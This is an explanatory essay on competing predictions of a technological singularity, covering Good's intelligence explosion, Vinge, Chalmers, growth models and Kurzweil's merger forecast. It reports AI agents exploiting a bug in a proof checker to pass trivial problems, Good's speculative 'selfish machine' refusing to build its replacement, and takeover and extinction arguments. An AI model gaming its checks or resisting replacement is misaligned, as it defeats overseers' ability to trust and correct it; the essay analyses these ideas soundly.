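# The Technological Singularity: Competing Predictions of Superhuman AI, a Global Brain, Mindplexes and an AI Governor

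## What a technological singularity is

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change, so that earlier models of human affairs stop working. Human brains have so far produced every theory, machine and institution, and economic and political forecasters assume this will continue. People who expect a singularity think this will stop being true, possibly within decades.

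Writers on the singularity disagree about what will happen. Some foresee a single AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Others foresee people merged with their machines, a planet-wide network that thinks, group minds made of smaller minds, or an AI that governs the world and holds back further change. Sceptics expect none of these. The meaning of the word has also changed over the years, so two people can both predict a singularity and mean incompatible things.

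### From von Neumann to Vinge

The best-known early use of the word is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for a mathematical journal after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in February 1957. Ulam paraphrased a conversation about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. He did not put the phrase in quotation marks or make clear which of the two men chose it. The passage does not discuss thinking machines, and it follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, but Ulam did not indicate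 how literally to take the comparison.

The idea that machines would overtake people arose separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser dates the first account of runaway machine improvement to 1959 and credits it to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". He opened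 the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also called it the last invention people need make, but only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and this looks more plausible today than it did for decades.

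Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with the kind of machine Good had described. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first publication on the subject. Later writers usually cite *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a NASA symposium ten years later. In it he quoted Ulam and Good at length and found both inadequate. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches. In his view, Good had understood that machine intelligence could run away but had not pursued the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools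 of rabbits.

Vinge expected a break with the past, not just faster change, and based this on an analogy with evolution. Other animals adapt largely at the pace of natural selection, in which variants are tested by whether they survive. Humans can simulate the outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. The analogy conveys the size of the change he had in mind but does not show that the change will come, and he admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow it.

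The word "singularity" reflects the same difficulty. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity fails, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, he said, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He had made a stronger claim in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts in its collection of predictions, calling things past that point "completely unknowable".

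In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) stood by that window, which now has about four years left. The prediction rested on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge knew that it also depended heavily on how much computing power the brain has, which was unsettled. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that machines would match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If the minority was right, the computers of the day might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

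### Four routes, then five scenarios

Vinge saw AI as only one possible cause of the singularity. In 1993 he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (2008), *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, offered five scenarios, any of which he thought possible by 2030. The 2008 list, as it appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, closely matches the earlier one, with one addition.

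| Route of 1993 | Scenario of 2008 | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" | AI | A computer |
| Intimate human-computer interfaces | Intelligence amplification | A person together with a computer |
| Biological science | Biomedical | A person with an improved brain |
| Large networks that "wake up" with their users | Internet | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases |
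| No separate route | Digital Gaia | The network of microprocessors embedded in objects |

Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising human ability through tools, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate mind. Vinge thought IA was probably easier to achieve than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He had hoped to conclude that IA was also safer, but he could not, because he thought amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with an evolved taste for deadly competition.

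Vinge's lists of routes to a singularity differ slightly between talks. In 2005 he treated bioscience as a branch of IA, and in 2010 he gave it no heading. By then he also regarded the number of routes as one of the strongest reasons to expect a singularity, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on them, many without knowing it. But several routes make an outcome more likely only if they can fail separately, and Vinge said in 1993 that every route except biology depended on better hardware. A long stall in computing would have blocked most of them together, which weakens his argument.

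Vinge also distinguished two speeds at which the singularity could arrive. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may argue afterwards about when it began. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and happens without obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible and had little optimism about it.

### Levels of intelligence

"Greater than human" covers a wide range of abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, uses a more demanding definition. He loosely defines artificial superintelligence as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation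 combined, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. A machine could outperform every individual scientist and still fall far short of this definition, because billions of people working in parallel can do much that even the best of them cannot do alone.

Vinge classified superhuman minds differently, by how they surpass human ones. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. To show that even this would be hard to contain, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running a million times faster. It would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but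 he doubted that those years would produce a single human insight.

The dog example is a good argument against equating intelligence with speed. It less clearly shows that there is a level of intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. People write things down, build instruments and correct one another's mistakes across generations, so a reader could accept the point about dogs and still doubt that human thought has a similar ceiling.

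The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added a form missing from Vinge's pair. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is of vastly higher quality. A collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present system across many general fields. Vinge's network route needs this collective form, even though "weak" and "strong" both describe a single mind. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If so, the distinction matters most for which form arrives first.

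### Three schools

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a piece for the institute that sorted them into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from a bolder one.

The accelerating change school observes that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Because technological change feeds on itself, they underestimate future change. The strong form of the thesis is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

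The event-horizon school argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong claim adds that only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one can know what it would do, which makes the future after its creation absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because you must play at its level to know where it will move.

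The third school, the intelligence explosion, takes its name from Good's idea. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

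The core claims are compatible and support one another. The faster technology advances, the sooner it can improve on the brain. The improved minds then speed up technology further, and past experience prepares nobody for the world they shape.

The strong claims cannot all be true. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim holds, this forecast is hopeless because it requires guessing what minds beyond ours will do. If the strong explosion claim holds, the forecast is wrong because research would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and progress would outpace the old trend. Yudkowsky pointed out both contradictions. The event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict, though less sharply, because the explosion claim predicts a rapid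 climb to the limits of physics, which would happen beyond the event horizon.

Absolute unpredictability is the hardest of the strong claims to defend. Someone who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it would beat her at chess. Vinge's 2005 wording, that the future beyond the singularity is *less* knowable, allows such predictions.

Ulam used the word "singularity" in print 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* piece, so Yudkowsky was wrong to credit Vinge with coining it. Yudkowsky also oversimplified when he placed Vinge in the event-horizon school. Vinge's 1993 essay draws on all three schools, since he took his dates from a hardware curve and his mechanism from I. J. Good.

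Yudkowsky also complained about a looser usage, in which the singularity is a kind of religion for technologists and carries no thesis at all. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, an introduction to the same special report that carried Vinge's scenarios, comes close to this usage. It criticizes the hope of escaping death by uploading one's mind to a computer. Some forecasters hold that hope, but Vinge's definition does not depend on it. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had begun, but described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is accelerating change in Yudkowsky's sense, and someone could accept it without believing that minds greater than ours now drive research.

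### Three questions that separate the predictions

Predictions differ on how far the new intelligence will exceed human ability. People could still follow events, and perhaps bargain, if the machines were only mildly superhuman, but not if the gap were like the one between dogs and humans.

It also matters whether one mind arrives or many. Vinge long compared the singularity to the rise of humans, a single species that overtook the rest. By 2010 he preferred the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and wondered whether the first minds would block later ones.

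The most intelligent party need not be the one in control. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency, which could be an AI or a human government that commands one. A network might also have nobody in charge.

One person can take several of the predictions seriously. Goertzel's *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) treats Kurzweil's account as one plausible scenario, and Goertzel himself proposed two others. One is the mindplex, a mind made of minds in which both the members and the whole are conscious. The other is the AI Nanny, a guardian AI that would delay the singularity for a fixed time.

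| Prediction | How far above human | One mind or many | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Very far | Usually one | The AI, unless its makers find a way to keep control |
| Merger with machines | Far, by degrees | Many | Enhanced people |
| Global brain | Above any single person | One network of many minds | No one |
| Mindplex | Above its members; how far is open | Both at once | The members and the whole together |
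| AI Nanny | Mildly | One | The AI, within a fixed mandate and term |
| No singularity | No runaway beyond human control of research | Many separate tools | People and their institutions |

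## Self-improving AI that far exceeds human intelligence

The oldest of these predictions is the intelligence explosion, and Good's argument for it has four steps.

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than people do.
3. People designed the machine, so a better designer can produce something better than it.
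4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

The second step follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The third requires that the first machine is not already close to the best that anyone could build. The fourth is harder to defend, because the definition compares the machine only with people and doesn't establish whether the second machine will be a better designer than the first, or by how much. Each machine could improve on the last without any of them ever passing a fixed level, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on never reaches 2.

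Three years earlier, Good (1962) had published a more concrete version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The same methods, at many times the expense, would then probably produce a machine with the potential of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

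He also considered how the plan might fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would translate languages and write poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought a ceiling was unlikely. A selfish machine might also decline to design a better one to replace it, so he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

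### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as separate premises so that an opponent could see exactly which one to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, a demanding form of superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will lead to AI+ soon after (within decades), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that (also within decades). He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over a half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

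Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people are getting steadily better at simulating machines. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He avoids the question of whether such a system would have a mind by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A system that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

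The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software is also limited, because beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

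The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines keep improving indefinitely but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than they were at the start.

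Chalmers expects the gains to hold up. He points out that fairly small differences in ability between people can lead to very large differences in what they design. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks because Turing worked on a problem that was ready to be solved. His success is little evidence of how fast returns fall once designers have used up the easy ideas, and sceptics of the singularity rely heavily on such diminishing returns.

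The thesis also assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, but Chalmers shows that the argument needs only an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. If programming ability explodes, so will any other ability that rises with it. But an explosion in programming ability might add little wisdom, so each link needs separate evidence. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness.

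All three premises carry the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers chose this narrow definition because the argument would be nearly empty if it meant only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. War, energy shortages and a ban on the research would all count as defeaters. He thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will to continue and deliberate prevention. The machines themselves could be unwilling, as in Good's case of the selfish machine. Prevention might be hard to sustain. When Chalmers discussed it at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff generally agreed that their government would not block such research, because another country might then build these systems first.

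### A simple model of runaway growth

Whether machines improve at a steady pace or run away depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. A simple equation makes this precise:

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here I is the AI's capability, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the pace at the start. The returns parameter, r, measures how strongly present capability raises the rate of further improvement. An AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if r is 1, about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5.

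If I starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then after t years I equals (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

| Years | I when r = 0.5 | I when r = 1 | I when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Chalmers describes a similar argument about speed alone, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. If computers double in speed after every two years of work, and AIs running on those computers do the work, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years.

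No real machine would become infinitely intelligent at that moment, because energy is finite and experiments take time. The infinity means that the model stopped describing the world at some earlier point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, notes that friction usually slows this kind of growth long before the singular point, which bends the curve into an S shape.

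Growth that follows an S-curve could flatten slightly above human ability or a million times above it, and the equation does not determine which. Superintelligence is possible even with r below 1. With r = 0.5, for example, I reaches 100 after 18 years. The value of r could also change, for instance by starting above 1 and falling as the easy improvements run out.

The model covers only part of what people mean by a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, divides the claim into three parts: some quantity grows, its growth accelerates, and the acceleration causes a break in human history. The equation addresses the acceleration but doesn't establish whether I measures anything that would change history.

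### Software, chip design and chip production

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of AI development takes time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops with very different delays.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops included |
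|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other techniques | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip design | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and produce a stock of new chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

AI is expected to take over the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip design requires physical experiments, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside those companies. Chip production would need advanced robots to mine materials and to build and run factories.

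The delays could shorten, and some parts of each loop are already faster. Developers can improve a trained model in much less than three months, and factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks. But printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, according to a rough estimate based on Nvidia's sales.

An explosion driven by software alone could therefore be sudden. One that required all three loops would probably be slower. Adding a loop can only speed progress up, but an explosion would require new factories only if better software and better chips were not enough to cause one.

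Progress accelerates if doubling research input more than doubles output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the resources behind it and arrives sooner. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This figure and r are different quantities with the same threshold of 1. If output rises as a fixed power of all the research done so far, and AI does all the research, 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 1.17. The ends of the range correspond to an r of −0.5, at which progress slows steadily, and 1.7, at which it keeps accelerating, so the evidence is compatible with either outcome.

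The percentages in the table are the authors' judgements. The authors assumed that AI already does all the work in the loop, though measurements have not shown it doing close to that share of AI research. They also did not account for regulation or conflict.

### Defining superintelligence, and four routes to it

Genewein and colleagues start from AGI, which they take to be a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ask what could come next. Their bar for superintelligence is higher than usual; Good, for example, required only that a machine beat any individual. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. It would also do so in virtually every field of human activity, which rules out a system that excels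 only at Go or at predicting the shapes of proteins.

They describe four routes from AGI to such a system:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. The authors estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and algorithms 3, and they round the product down.
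- **New paradigms.** Researchers find a different kind of architecture or training method. The authors consider this close to impossible to forecast.
- **Groups of AIs.** Many AGIs work together as automated companies or trade in markets, and the group can do what no member can.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. It can write better code and design better chips, but it can also produce training data for its successors or divide work among specialists and spend the savings on further growth.

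Several of these could happen at once, and progress on one would help the others. Good's argument covers only the last. If self-improvement stalled, developers could still run millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person. They could copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, which a company cannot do with its best engineer. The authors find it hard to deny that such a workforce would amount to superintelligence. They are less sure that copies of one model would gain from working together as people with different expertise do.

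They also list seven sources of friction, and regard the strength of each as an open question. Developers might run out of good training data, or the supply of money, chips and energy might not keep up with what scaling needs. Large pretrained neural networks might be unable to reach AGI. Research might also become harder as a field matures. For example, keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The authors think this may be only a minor obstacle, because a little over a year of growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost, though these would still have to wait for experimental results.

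Another possible friction is an "abstraction barrier". Current systems learn from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. According to the paper, a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton probably could not reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but the standard is very high. No individual of that period could have done so either, and humanity needed more than two centuries of mathematics and experiment.

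Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and nobody knows how to score general ability above the human level. In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organisers. If a self-improvement loop had used that checker to judge changes, it would have favoured agents that were better at cheating over agents that were better at mathematics.

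The last friction is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or after a serious accident. It corresponds to what Chalmers calls defeaters. Like him, the authors expect military and economic competition to work against such a slowdown.

### Why the gap might be very large

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both reject the idea that machines will level off slightly above human intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one as soon as we were able to. Yudkowsky has argued that the difference between a dull person and Einstein looks large to people but is small on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, so an improving AI could pass Einstein soon after passing the dull person. In his 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he put the eventual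 gap in power between AI and humans at "orders of magnitude".

Physical limits on the human brain support part of this case. Good suggested in 1962 that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making us top-heavy, and that neurons may be about as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. He expected electronic components to work about a million times faster than neurons. A data centre can also be much larger than a human head, so it would be a strange coincidence if machine intelligence had the same limit as ours.

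This shows that physical limits leave a great deal of room above human intelligence, but not that machines can easily reach it. Machines whose gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, stall about 21% above their starting point, however far away the physical limits are. The abstraction barrier is a better reason to expect progress to stop near the human level, because it links the limit to human data. Even then, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AIs might go much further than any single AI.

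The most recent full statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present techniques will cause human extinction, because developers cannot choose precisely which goals the systems they train end up with, and people would lose a conflict with a mind so far beyond their own. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argue at length over a further question, whether one project could get all the way to superintelligence ahead of everyone else.

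### Predicting a mind greater than ours

Vinge's strongest claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after superintelligence. If true, it would rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. The usual reply is that a chess player can predict that she will lose to Deep Blue without predicting its moves. She would need Deep Blue's skill to predict a move, but to predict the result she needs to know only that it plays to win and how strong it is.

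In his 1965 paper, Good was confident that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, but he doubted that he could guess the principles they would use.

The reply refutes the claim that nothing is predictable, but chess is an unusually favourable example because we know that each player wants to checkmate the other. Nobody knows in advance what a superintelligence would aim for, so the chess argument supports only the conditional prediction that it would probably achieve whatever it pursued. Chalmers makes the related suggestion that the values of an AI++ may largely determine what happens in its world. If people built machines that valued scientific progress, and those machines passed this value on to their successors, we could expect a great deal of science without knowing any of the discoveries in advance.

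Chess also leaves much room for skill. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Some real problems may also leave little room for greater intelligence to help. Genewein and colleagues note that no system could simulate complex weather precisely far into the future, and that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still be subject to the laws of physics and to mathematical limits on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. Humans can therefore make some predictions about what lies beyond the singularity.

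However, a chess player cannot add a new piece to the board, whereas a superintelligence might use technology that people have not yet imagined. This makes its methods harder to foresee than a grandmaster's moves, and a defence against every method we can think of could still fail. Vinge's comparison with rabbits illustrates this. A rabbit that understood how far people surpass it could predict that it would not control them, but not that they would build roads.

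## Kurzweil's forecast that humans will merge with their machines

Ray Kurzweil thinks people can add machine intelligence to their own brains and become the superior minds themselves, unlike Vinge's rabbit, which has no way to become a person. His forecast combines a theory about the pace of technology, which he uses to set his dates, with a claim that people will merge with machines. The theory could be right even if the claim is wrong, since computers could improve on schedule without anyone merging with them.

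### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve, starting slowly while people learn to use it, then speeding up, then slowing again as the method nears its limits. By then engineers have usually found a replacement, which starts a new S-curve, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially even though each curve flattens.

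Computing is his main example. It has passed through electromechanical calculators (the US census used them in 1890), relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

The argument is weakest at the move from one method to the next. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a new method will be ready when the old one stalls, and four such transitions are a small sample.

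Kurzweil also gives a mathematical version. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives ordinary exponential growth, the case r = 1 in the earlier model of self-improvement. He then adds spending on computers, which itself grows exponentially:

dW/dt = c·e^(bt)·W, so W grows as exp((c/b)·e^(bt))

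This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The solution Kurzweil printed has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly, but his starting equations do give a double exponential. Even so, W remains finite at every date, as Kurzweil accepts. By "singularity" he means change so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow it.

For evidence he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and about one year by 2001. He fitted a formula to the data:

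log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023.

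Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of late 2022, the RTX 4090, fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. It cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars, and performs about 8 × 10^13 standard operations a second, some 240 times too few. In the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks, the shortfall is about 30 times. Kurzweil would reply that errors of this size hardly matter, because they delay the forecast by only five to eight years if computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the delay is ten to sixteen years.

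Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used a slightly lower figure for the brain, 10^16, and laid out a series of steps.

| Step | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's raw power | By 2010 | Japan's K computer reached 10^16 in late 2011 |
| A personal computer does the same | About 2020 | Missed |
| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | About 2025 | Missed |
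| A computer passes the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a person | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| The singularity | 2045 | Open |

The third row is important because Kurzweil thought that copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software for human-level AI. Developers have instead made rapid progress by training large neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans. He had mentioned this possibility too in 2001, when he expected computers to read the world's literature for themselves during the 2010s. A missed step therefore need not delay the later ones, but it does mean his steps were not a reliable account of how AI would arrive.

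Kurzweil chose 2045 based on how much computing power he expected the world to have. He estimated that by then $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined, and that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. Each year's new machines would therefore have a billion times the raw capacity of humanity. But the growth curve has no special point at 2045, and a forecaster who thought a thousand times humanity's capacity was enough for a singularity would have picked an earlier year.

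Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but he has been less consistent about the size of the gain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. He told the *Guardian* in 2024 that the increase would be a millionfold, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence for measuring either figure.

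### What merging would involve

*The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, describes Kurzweil's career as an effort to correct the view of AI as an external threat. Kurzweil wants people to think of AI as something they will become.

Kurzweil expects the merger to happen through nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. In the 2005 book, billions of them enter the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They first supply virtual reality from inside the nervous system and later extend thought. In the 2024 book, they connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract reasoning, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. A person would then draw on extra thinking capacity much as a phone draws on a data centre. Biological capacity is fixed and the machine part would at least double every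 year, so Kurzweil concludes that most human thought will eventually be non-biological.

Vinge's case for amplifying people supports part of Kurzweil's forecast. Vinge argued that evolution has already done the hardest work, and that building up from within ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then building it. He also cited two biologists' ideas as precedents. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms drives evolution.

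But most of the projects Vinge proposed need no surgery. He wanted chess teams of people and computers, software that helps groups work together, and computer access that doesn't tie the user to one place. These are easy because they use the eyes, ears and hands that people already have. An implant has to replace those channels with something better, and Vinge gives little reason to think this is easier than building an AI.

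### How much an implant can carry

Vinge wrote in 1993 that a brain-computer link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to choose from menus. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but scientists would first have to learn the fine wiring of vision, and surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

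Links out of the brain are approaching the first figure. In 2023 a Stanford University team reported that a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her cortex, with about one word in four wrong. That is about 50 bits a second as plain computer text, at eight bits a character. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which lowers the rate to about 6. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first volunteer moved a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. In 2025 a competitor, Paradromics, claimed more than 200 bits a second in sheep by decoding which sounds the animals were hearing, which is easier than decoding what a person wants to say.

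Links into the brain are much further behind. PRIMA, a retinal implant that restored some reading ability to patients in a trial published in 2025, has 378 pixels and refreshes about 30 times a second. Even if every pixel delivered one bit per refresh, the implant would deliver about 11,000 bits a second, roughly 1% of Vinge's figure for the optic nerve.

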